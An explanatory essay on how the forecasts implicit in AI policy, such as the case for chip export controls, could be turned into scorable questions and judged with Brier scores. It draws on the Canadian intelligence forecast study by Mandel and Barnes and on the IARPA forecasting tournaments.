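# Keeping Score on the Technical Forecasts Behind AI Policy

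## What a policy rationale predicts and how a prediction is scored

Governments base artificial intelligence (AI) policy partly on predictions about technology. An official who restricts chip sales to a rival country expects the shortage to slow that country's AI developers. A legislator who writes special duties for very large models expects larger models to be more dangerous. In principle, someone could record these predictions in advance and score them against what happens, as meteorologists have long done with rain forecasts, but people seldom do this in AI policy.

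A policy rationale is the set of reasons that officials or advocates give in public for a policy. Most rationales depend on at least one implicit forecast, a prediction that must come true for the reasons to hold but that nobody has stated in a checkable form. Adding a measurable outcome, a deadline and a named source turns it into a forecast question. Settling the question means using that source to decide what happened. A register would be a dated, public log of these questions, the probabilities people gave and the outcomes.

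Parts of a system for scoring policy forecasts already exist. A Canadian intelligence unit attached numbers to its forecasts for years, and researchers scored them. US intelligence agencies have sponsored forecasting tournaments and run an internal prediction market, regulators publish estimates of what new rules will cost and achieve, and a public platform has collected forecasts on technology policy. In AI, four rationales are specific enough to check at least in part. They concern US export controls on chips, the US estimate of how many AI chips the Chinese firm Huawei would make in 2025, laws that use training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a marker of risk, and the belief that electricity will limit AI growth.

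### The prediction inside a policy

"Every policy is a prediction," Scoblic and Tetlock wrote in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021). Their essay opens with three examples: tax cuts will speed up economic growth, sanctions will slow Iran's nuclear program, and travel restrictions will reduce COVID-19 infections. Each example claims that a policy will cause a result, and the policy makes little sense if that claim is false.

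Forecasting is only one part of policy. *One without the Other?* (Gleditsch, 2022) separates predictions about what each option would lead to from what people want to achieve, what they could do, and how to weigh the results against each other. Two officials might agree that chip controls will cost American firms sales and set Chinese developers back by a year, and still disagree about whether the delay is worth the lost sales. A score can show whether the year's delay was a reasonable thing to expect, but it can't settle that disagreement.

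The predictions stay unstated partly because the people who make them have little to gain from being checked. Sam Winter-Levy and Jacob Trefethen, writing for Good Authority, point out that established commentators are already at the top of their profession, so a public record of their accuracy can only embarrass them. Officials are in much the same position. But some forecasters also defend imprecision on its merits. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) reports that forecasters argued "vigorously" for it, saying that strict definitions stop them from expressing what they mean and that numbers suggest false precision. This argument has some merit. "Iran will back down" conveys in a few words that Iran will accept less than it wanted, and any measurable substitute will lose part of that meaning.

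### Three kinds of claim

A case for chip controls usually runs together claims of three different kinds.

"China will make few advanced chips next year" is a prediction. Counting the chips will show whether it was right, regardless of why China made that many.

A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition holds. An example is "If the United States keeps its controls, the best Chinese model will trail the best American one at the end of next year." If Washington drops the controls in March, the forecast is void.

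"Chinese models trail because of the controls" is a counterfactual claim. It compares the actual world with one in which the United States never imposed the controls, which nobody can observe. Observation can settle claims about future facts, and conditional forecasts whose condition came true, but it cannot settle this claim, even though the policy's effect is what a government wants to know.

The conditional forecast can easily turn into the counterfactual claim without anyone noticing. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny 2022) describes a policy decision as an if/then statement: if the United States does X, outcome Z will occur instead of the status quo outcome Y. Once the government has done X, anyone can check whether Z occurred, but no one can observe whether Y would have occurred without X.

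Suppose that before the decision, an adviser forecasts a probability of 0.8 that Chinese models will trail if the controls go ahead and 0.6 if they don't. The difference of 20 percentage points is the adviser's estimate of the controls' effect. If the government then imposes the controls, the 0.6 forecast can't be scored because its condition wasn't met. A colleague who thought the controls were useless and forecast 0.8 in both cases would get the same score as the adviser, even though they disagreed about the effect the decision depended on. Methods exist for testing counterfactual claims, but they need comparisons that a score on one outcome doesn't provide.

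### "Could", "likely" and no date

A prediction can be scored only if it is definite enough to be wrong. Winter-Levy and Trefethen collected newspaper columns from the weeks around the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Bret Stephens wrote that Iran would "sooner or later" "probably" get its bomb, but he gave no deadline, so no number of years without a bomb would prove him wrong. David Brooks wrote that members of Congress who voted for the deal "may" be backing something that raised the chance of war, but he didn't say by how much. Nicholas Kristof wrote that killing the deal would increase the odds of an Iranian bomb. Congress didn't kill the deal, so his forecast couldn't have been scored even if he had given a number.

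"Could" is the vaguest word a forecast can use. As Gleditsch notes, calling an outcome possible rules out almost nothing except a probability of exactly zero. "Export controls could slow Chinese AI" is compatible with Chinese AI speeding up. Other words carry some information, but readers disagree widely about what probabilities they convey. Lehner and colleagues cite a study in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked 1,700 people about such phrases, most put a "real possibility" between about 20% and 80%.

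A missing deadline causes a separate problem. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two defences that forecasters in trouble fall back on: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. A deadline rules out the second defence, and a numerical threshold rules out much of the first. Without them, as Philip Tetlock told a class whose transcript Edge (2015) published, a commentator can appear to make a bold prediction with little risk of being proved wrong.

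Vague forecasts can sometimes be scored, but it takes a lot of effort and the results are incomplete. Lehner's group extracted 237 predicted events from 14 published documents, most of them political forecasts from the private firm Stratfor. Readers of each document estimated the probability its author had meant for each event. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, then judged whether the events had occurred. For the prediction that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, three readers put the intended probability at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and the two people judging the outcome disagreed about whether it had happened. The group could call 187 of the 237 events true or false, which left about a fifth unscored. The scores for the rest depend on readers' guesses about what an author meant, and the author can dispute those guesses.

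### Turning one sentence into three questions

Doing the work in advance takes less effort. A typical sentence in AI policy is "Limiting chips will keep Chinese models behind."

Spokojny recommends breaking a policy into its causal steps and asking a question about each. His example is sending American weapons to Ukraine. The weapons have to arrive, Ukrainians have to train on them, enough have to reach the battlefield, they have to make a measurable difference there, Russian strategy has to suffer, and Ukraine has to win. The chip sentence has a shorter chain. Chinese factories have to fail to replace the chips that the controls keep out, the shortage has to make Chinese developers do smaller training runs, and the smaller runs have to keep their models behind.

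Whoever writes the question then has to make each term measurable. "Few chips" needs a number, and "advanced" needs a fixed definition, such as any chip fast enough to require a US export licence under the rules in force on 1 January 2027. "Behind" is harder to define, because a Chinese model might trail on difficult reasoning problems and lead on price. The writer has to pick one meaning and should say that the question doesn't cover the others.

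Each question then needs a deadline and a named source that will settle it. In 2008 Bryan Caplan and Raphael Frank bet on whether deaths from terrorism and riots in France would exceed 500 over the following decade, but they didn't agree in advance on whose count to use. In 2018 they still couldn't agree on who had won, as Gleditsch recounts. Caplan counted 256 deaths from terrorism in a standard database and apparently none from rioting. Frank counted more than 500 because he included many people killed by the police and the victims of a German airliner that its co-pilot crashed in the French Alps.

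The table gives one possible result for the chip sentence, with thresholds and probabilities invented for illustration. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, and the AI Index is an annual survey from Stanford University.

| Forecast question | Deadline | Source that settles it | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: will Chinese firms make fewer than 2 million advanced AI chips during 2027? | 31 December 2027 | The US Commerce Department's first public estimate for the year | 0.9 |
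| Compute: will every Chinese model released by the deadline have a training compute below 10^27 operations? | 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI's database, as it stands on 31 March 2028 | 0.7 |
| Gap: if the US controls stay in force throughout 2027, will a Chinese model equal or beat the best American one? | 31 December 2027 | The AI Index, 2028 edition | 0.2 |

A "yes" on the gap question would count against the rationale, so the 0.2 there reflects fair confidence that Chinese models will stay behind. Both sources have weaknesses, so a careful author would name a substitute for each. The Commerce Department has an interest in the answer because it administers the export controls, and the AI Index might drop its comparison of the two countries.

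### The Brier score

The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who was certain every time and wrong every time. (Some tournaments use Brier's original version, which comes out twice as large.)

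Suppose that at the end of 2027 Chinese chip output was below the threshold, that one Chinese developer did a training run of more than 10^27 operations, and that the controls stayed but no Chinese model caught up. The outcomes are 1, 0 and 0.

- Chips: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Compute: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49
- Gap: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The three penalties sum to 0.54, for an average of 0.18. The adviser did better than someone who answered 0.5 to every question, who would have scored 0.25. Nine-tenths of the adviser's penalty comes from the compute question. The argument's conclusion came true but its middle step failed, which means Chinese models stayed behind for some reason other than the one given. Scoring the gap question alone would have missed this and made the adviser look right.

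The score of a forecast worded as vaguely as "likely" depends on the probability the word stands for. If the event happens, the penalty is 0.04 for a probability of 0.8 and 0.49 for a probability of 0.3.

Does the score tempt people to exaggerate? It shouldn't. Let the true chance of an event be p and let the forecaster say q. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, writes out the average:

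p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, which the forecaster can't reduce, and (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when q equals p. An adviser who believes 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for hedging at 0.5, and 0.30 for exaggerating to 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters expect the lowest penalty for reporting what they believe. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that this incentive disappears when only the winner gets a prize, because people in second or third place near the end do better by gambling on extreme forecasts.

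Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared fairly. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency scores 0.25. Where it rains on one day in ten, the same method gets a better score of 0.09. An adviser may therefore have an excellent score only because they picked questions with obvious answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two advisers with the same overall score can differ in calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about 80% of the events given a probability of 0.8 should happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Four imaginary advisers, who each forecast the same 20 events, ten of which happen, show how an adviser can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

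| Adviser | Forecasts | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on all 20 | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 on ten (8 come true), 0.2 on ten (2 come true) | Perfect | Good | 0.16 |
| C | 0.6 on ten (all come true), 0.4 on ten (none come true) | Poor, too timid | Perfect | 0.16 |
| D | 1.0 on ten (8 come true), 0 on ten (2 come true) | Poor, too bold | Good | 0.20 |

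Adviser A is always well calibrated but no use to anyone. B and C have the same score, but C sorted every event correctly and was only underconfident. A minister who knew C's record could read 0.6 as "almost certainly" and do very well. D knows exactly as much as B but scores worse because D overstates it. This is why Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, split the Brier score into separate terms for calibration and discrimination when they scored 1,514 intelligence forecasts.

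Measuring discrimination also requires counting false alarms. The economist Paul Samuelson joked that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions. A log that records only the warnings that came true would make anyone who warns often look accurate.

### Why a handful of questions cannot rank advisers

Suppose one adviser scores 0.18 on the three chip questions and another scores 0.22. This difference doesn't show that the first is the better forecaster. Under the formula above, an error of ten percentage points adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected penalty, and luck affects the scores by much more than that.

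If the true chance is 0.5 on every question, a perfect forecaster says 0.5 and scores 0.25 each time. A rival who is always ten points off says 0.6 or 0.4, and scores 0.16 when leaning the right way and 0.36 when leaning the wrong way. The rival's average is 0.26, which is worse by 0.01, but the score on a single question typically varies by 0.1, ten times that difference. Averaging reduces this variation only with the square root of the number of questions. MacKay calculates that the rival still beats the perfect forecaster 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. With three questions, the rival wins by leaning the right way at least twice, which happens half the time. With ten questions, the rival wins 38% of the time.

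Winter-Levy and Trefethen suggested that commentators make one testable prediction a week, which would give about 50 a year for grading each commentator. On the same assumptions, the inferior forecaster would still outscore the perfect one in about one year out of four.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can only compare forecasters with each other. For two people whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1, MacKay wants a gap of more than 0.02 in their average scores over 100 questions before ruling out luck. He won his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes from this test that he probably got lucky.

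Luck has more influence on who wins when a tournament has many contestants. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions and 300 contestants, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters give nearly identical forecasts and so finish close together, while the weaker ones' scores vary more, and with so many contestants, some of the weaker ones get lucky and finish ahead. When Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters from the simulation, skill mattered more, though still less than one would guess. His model assumes that contestants err independently, which he concedes is unrealistic, since people who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. But the basic difficulty doesn't depend on that model. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting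 Platforms* (2021) observes that with ten questions and 200 forecasters, the top three may owe their places as much to luck as to skill.

Questions drawn from a single policy rationale carry even less information than their number suggests, because they tend to have correlated answers. If Chinese chip output in 2027 differs from what everyone expected, training runs and model quality may well differ too, and an adviser who misjudged chip output will get three questions wrong because of one mistake. To rank advisers on AI policy, a register would need hundreds of questions spread over many policies. Far fewer could show which step of a particular argument had failed.

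## Canada's intelligence analysts: scoring forecasts taken from written reports

The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, part of Canada's Privy Council Office, writes reports on foreign developments for senior officials. Between March 2005 and December 2011, one of its divisions recorded numerical probabilities for most of the predictions in its reports. Mandel and Barnes later scored 1,514 of these predictions, which concerned the Middle East and Africa. Their study is the closest precedent for a register of AI policy forecasts, because it took predictions from official reports and marked them right or wrong.

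### A number behind each phrase

Alan Barnes directed the division, which had 15 analysts over the period. His co-author David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, described the arrangement in Policy Options in 2014. Barnes gave the analysts a fixed list of probability terms with numerical equivalents, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely" and 9 in 10 for "almost certain". The full scale had nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10.

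In one report, an analyst judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. In another, an analyst thought distrust between a country and a group was "almost certain [9/10]" to stop their partnership from growing into a stronger alliance. The second forecast had no deadline, so the researchers inferred one from the period the report covered.

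Policymakers never saw the numbers because the division left them out of the finished reports. The numbers' first use was to remind analysts what their words were supposed to mean. Some analysts still disliked them. According to Barnes, as reported by Dhami (2018) in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, their reasons included the difficulty of calculating a figure for such events and a fear that numbers would mislead.

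### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514 forecasts

The analysts sorted every judgment in a report into one of three types, and their manager made the final decision. The types were unconditional forecasts (plain predictions), conditional forecasts, and explanatory judgments, which give the probable cause of something that has already happened or is under way. When a judgment appeared twice, as in the opening summary and the body, only the first appearance counted.

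Mandel and Barnes scored only the unconditional forecasts, and they lost some of those at each step.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numeric probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts left after removing 30 by teams and 18 with missing data | 1,514 |

Two subject experts from outside the division judged whether the forecast events had happened. Each coded a separate set of forecasts, but both coded the same 50 as a check and agreed on 90% of them. Random coding mistakes would make accurate analysts look worse, so such mistakes can't explain a good result, but leniency shared by both experts could.

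Experts also rated each forecast as easier or harder and as more or less important for policy. Barnes, who had run the division, reviewed these ratings, so he helped decide how hard its questions had been. The scores measure the division's performance better than any one analyst's, since a manager reviewed each forecast and colleagues often commented on it.

### What the scores showed

In 94% of forecasts, excluding the few at exactly 5/10, the analysts gave a probability above 5/10 to an event that happened or below 5/10 to one that didn't.

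A finer measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If one event that happened and one that didn't are picked at random, the area is the chance that the analysts gave the higher probability to the one that happened, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The division scored 0.940, and senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones, at 0.951 against 0.909.

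The average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts by grouping all the forecasts that shared a stated probability, which gave nine groups:

B = VI − DI + CI

VI = ō(1 − ō)

DI = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

CI = (1/N) × Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)²

Here ō is the share of all N events that happened. For group k, Nₖ is the number of forecasts, fₖ is the stated probability and ōₖ is the share of the group's events that happened. The variance term, VI, is the score a forecaster would get by giving ō as the probability of every event. Discrimination, DI, is large when events happen much more often in some groups than in others, and it lowers the score. Calibration error, CI, raises the score.

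Three of the imaginary advisers from the previous section show how the parts combine.

| Forecaster | Variance | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser B, well calibrated | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Adviser C, too timid | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Adviser D, too bold | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Canadian division | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.074 |

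The division's discrimination score was 0.182, which is 76% of the variance term of 0.240. The best political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study reached about 20%.

The Canadian analysts' probabilities tracked the frequency of events fairly closely, even though the analysts were often writing about single decisions by particular governments, with no long series of past cases to count. These results bear on a common objection to using numbers in such cases. Jeremy Levin, in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), argues that probabilities suit cases with plenty of data, such as how many shoppers will stop at a display. For one person's response to an unfamiliar invitation, Levin would have analysts rate how certain their reasoning is instead.

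### Underconfidence, and a way to correct it

Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. On average, the stated probabilities were about 7.6 percentage points too close to 50 percent. The median gap was larger on harder questions (10.6 points, versus 4.4 on easier ones) and on more important questions (7.1 points, versus 4.4 on less important ones).

This reverses the usual finding that people are overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the difference. The analysts had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers, and a mistake on an important question would hurt them more. They made few forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6, though, so they weren't simply hedging.

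In a later experiment, reported in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of cities, a task with little of the usual pressure. They expected overconfidence, and found it when analysts gave ranges meant to contain the true population 90% of the time. But the same analysts were underconfident when they judged which of two cities was larger. Accountability therefore can't fully explain the underconfidence, and the direction of the bias depends partly on the kind of question.

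Because the division's bias was consistent, Mandel and Barnes could correct for it after the fact. They replaced each forecast f with a more extreme value t:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When a is 1, the forecasts don't change. Larger values push forecasts away from 0.5. The researchers tried values from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1 and got the best calibration at 2.2, which turns 0.75 into about 0.92 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The typical deviation from perfect calibration (the square root of CI) fell from 12.7% to 4.2%. Discrimination doesn't change, because the same forecasts stay grouped together with new probabilities. By the formula above, the Brier score would fall from 0.074 to about 0.060.

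The division's nine-point scale didn't include values like 0.92, so Mandel and Barnes also rounded each forecast to the nearest value on the scale. This coarser adjustment still reduced the deviation to 4.6%.

| Analyst's number (out of 10) | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Mandel and Barnes chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the correction might improve new forecasts less. They advise other organisations to study their own records before copying it. Policymakers who already adjust for the division's timidity would be correcting its forecasts twice. The cruder version also turns "almost certain" into "certain", which is hard to justify in any forecast about a foreign government.

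### The forecasts that nobody could score

The outcomes of 381 numeric forecasts, about 20%, were ambiguous, usually because the wording was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. The coders marked these events as partly occurring, partly not occurring, or unknown. To check whether leaving them out had made the analysts look more accurate, Mandel and Barnes recalculated the Brier score with the three categories given outcome values of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. The score rose from 0.074 to 0.090.

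That test is lenient. A forecast of 0.9 on an "unknown" event gets a penalty of 0.16, but it would get 0.81 if the event had not happened. A stricter test gives every ambiguous forecast a penalty of 0.25, the score for always guessing 50%. The average is then about 0.11, which is still good.

A further 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number, because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" that the division considered too vague to translate. Mandel and Barnes assumed that readers would take these words to mean a 50% chance, so they assigned these forecasts 0.5 and recalculated the score, which was 0.097.

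The main result still holds. But although the division's director had set out to make its language precise, about a third of the unconditional forecasts could not be scored because they lacked either a number or a clear outcome.

Even more forecasts were lost when the researchers worked from words alone. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could code only 2,013 of them, or 56%. They translated terms such as "likely" into numbers themselves. The codable forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. When they gave all 1,609 uncodable forecasts a probability of 0.5, the whole set still did far better than various guesswork strategies. This shows that the vague forecasts didn't cancel out the value of the clear ones, though it doesn't show that the vague forecasts were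 any good.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of this research. They found that analysts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not they had assigned numbers. But their new analysis showed that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretations of the probability words. Since the division removed its numbers before publication, the score of 0.074 measures the accuracy of the probabilities the analysts intended, and the forecasts as policymakers understood them were probably less accurate. Mandel and Irwin recommend putting numbers in the forecasts that policymakers receive.

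### Whether the questions were easy

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, praised the study but doubted that its scores could be compared with those from other studies, because the questions may differ in difficulty, just as weather is harder to forecast in a changeable climate than in a steady one. The Canadian forecasts were also short-term, with 59% covering less than six months and 96% less than a year. Tetlock's experts had often forecast five years ahead or more, and they had answered anonymously.

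More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, so the analysts were nearly certain and right. The expert coders classed 55% of the questions as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers ask what they were harder than. The coders also made these ratings in hindsight, when events tend to look more predictable than they were.

It may be hard to judge how difficult a question was even after the outcome is known. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. The date passes without one, and a coder marks the question as easy. But one nervous junior officer could have started a clash, so a forecaster who gave it a substantial probability may have understood the situation better than one who gave it almost none.

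The variance term is 0.240, close to its maximum of 0.25. Its size depends on how analysts word their predictions, so it can't show whether the questions were hard. Suppose an analyst writes "peace is almost certain to hold" about ten quiet borders and "war is very unlikely" about ten others. If all 20 stay quiet, ten of the predicted events have happened and ten haven't, so the variance term is 0.25 even though none of the questions was difficult.

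Mandel and Barnes had some evidence from the start that easy questions hadn't caused the underconfidence. If they had, it should have been worse on the easier questions, but it was worse on the harder ones. But this argument depends on the ratings that Tetlock and Mellers distrust. The 2017 paper added two tests that don't. First, the analysts did as well on key judgments, the main conclusions of a report, as on forecasts in general, so minor predictions weren't inflating the score. Second, Mandel and Barnes report in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* that forecasts with probabilities of 0.05 or lower, or 0.95 or higher, which analysts presumably found easiest, discriminated less well than the rest and were no better calibrated.

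These tests make it unlikely that trivial predictions produced the result. But both compare one set of Canadian forecasts with another, so they leave the original objection mostly unanswered. If the secretariat mainly wrote about matters that any specialist could foresee a few months ahead, its key judgments would also be easy to get right. Giving the same questions to different forecasters would test this. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, recommends trials of this kind for comparing intelligence methods.

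Tetlock and Mellers raise another problem, which they say also affects their own work. The Brier score penalises a missed event and a false alarm equally, but governments don't consider them equally bad. An analyst who was wrong only once, about the outbreak of World War III, would have an excellent score. Over 1,514 forecasts, one total miss adds less than 0.001 to the average. A register of AI forecasts would have the same weakness if a government is worried about one rare and very damaging event.

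### What AI policy documents leave out

The Canadian analysts marked which of their sentences were forecasts and recorded what each probability word meant as they wrote. Experts outside the division later judged what had happened. AI policy documents seldom come with marked forecasts, defined probability words or outside judgments of the outcomes. For example, an official might write that export controls "could" slow Chinese AI, but "could" is one of the words the division refused to translate into a number.

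Anyone who wants to score such a document has to infer its probabilities afterwards, as Lehner and colleagues did with political forecasts. Two of their readers inferred noticeably different probabilities, averaging 0.71 and 0.62. Readers may also substitute their own opinions. Mandel's 2019 paper re-examines a US study in which five analysts gave their own forecast on a question, read an intelligence report, and then estimated the probability that the report conveyed. Their forecasts and estimates had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel argues that the analysts' own beliefs had influenced their readings, though some agreement is natural because a sensible analyst will often agree with a sensible report. This risk is at least as great in AI policy, where most expert readers already have a view on chip controls.

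The Canadian method also covers only part of a policy rationale. Mandel and Barnes did not score conditional forecasts or explanations, which together made up 40% of the division's judgments. The case for chip controls depends heavily on both kinds of judgment.

Officials defending an AI policy may not be as accurate, or as timid, as the Canadian analysts. The secretariat's job was to inform decisions without recommending them, whereas officials who write a policy rationale are trying to persuade people and have a reason to sound surer than the evidence allows.

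In the Canadian practice, writing down a number during drafting is quick, but checking outcomes takes far longer. Mandel finds it unsurprising that intelligence organisations hardly ever check them, given the time involved.

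## The IARPA forecasting tournaments

Mandel and Barnes couldn't tell how hard their Canadian questions were, because nobody else had forecast the same events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, avoided this problem by giving rival teams the same questions.

IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme began in 2010. Averaging many people's forecasts usually works better than trusting one person's, but IARPA saw two gaps in the research, according to Route Fifty's *Spymasters in search of forecasting software to enhance intell analysis* (2010). Nobody had worked out how best to weight the forecasts of a large crowd using information about its members (the "aggregative" part of the name), and researchers had done little to test ways of producing conditional forecasts (the "contingent" part).

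### Rival teams and a common benchmark

Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and chose their own methods of collecting and combining forecasts. The intelligence agencies supplied the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Every day, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator, who scored them with the Brier rule once the outcomes were known. The benchmark was the plain average of a group's forecasts. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the target was to improve on the benchmark by more than 50%. If the benchmark scored 0.20, a team would have to score below 0.10.

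The tournaments ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. The other four teams did not compete after the second year.

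The project's best method gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues put its lead at 60% over the control group, whose members worked alone without training, and at 40% over the other teams. Its lead over the benchmark was about 70%, according to the government case study. The lead over the other teams is the hardest to interpret because four of the five teams had trouble recruiting and keeping enough volunteers for the task, which took each volunteer about an hour a week.

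### What made forecasts more accurate

The Good Judgment Project also ran experiments on its own volunteers, and these give clearer evidence of what worked. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The 2,246 people who started were not representative of the public, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training.

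The researchers randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12.

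The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. ACE used Brier's original scale, so the published figures are halved here.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained individuals | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Untrained teams | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
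| Trained teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training and teamwork both helped, though trained teams did no better than untrained teams in a question's first and last weeks. Timing mattered about as much as skill, since superforecasters in the first week scored roughly the same as untrained individuals in the last. Policy forecasts resemble first-week forecasts because officials have to decide before most of the news arrives.

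If luck had put the superforecasters in the top 2%, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. Some of their advantage came from effort, since they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. They also had talented colleagues and a flattering title. The project never gave those to ordinary forecasters for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the superforecasters' ability from the effect of this special treatment.

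The largest single gain came from arithmetic. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and collaboration with about 10% each, and better aggregation with a further 35% over a plain average. (The baselines differ, so the percentages don't add up to a total.) The method first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p). Without its weights, it combines the odds of n people like this:

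O = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(a/n)

The combined probability is O/(1 + O). The exponent a stretches the result away from 50%, as it did in the correction to the Canadian forecasts. If everyone says 70%, an exponent of 2.6 raises the combined forecast to 90%. The reason for stretching is different here. If three people each arrive at 70% after reading different reports, someone who had read all three would probably be surer than any of them, so the average understates what the group knows. The full method also discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records.

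### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. The claim spread quickly, and the Washington Times (2014) repeated it alongside an interview with one of the superforecasters, a pharmacist who did her research on Google.

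For this claim, people usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and three colleagues. It formed part of a case study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. The study compared the Intelligence Community Prediction Market with a pool of Good Judgment volunteers on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. In the market, which was classified and has since closed, analysts traded points on the outcomes of events. The volunteers, a mix of regular forecasters and superforecasters, stated their probabilities directly. The project's best algorithm for combining the volunteers' forecasts was 34.7% more accurate than the market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment.

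This doesn't support what Ignatius wrote. The study had no group made up only of superforecasters, as Good Judgment confirmed to Arb, a research consultancy that reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Even a 2017 paper by Mellers and Tetlock wrongly credited the result to superforecasters. Ignatius also can't have relied on the finished study, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen earlier data, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they don't know what he was shown.

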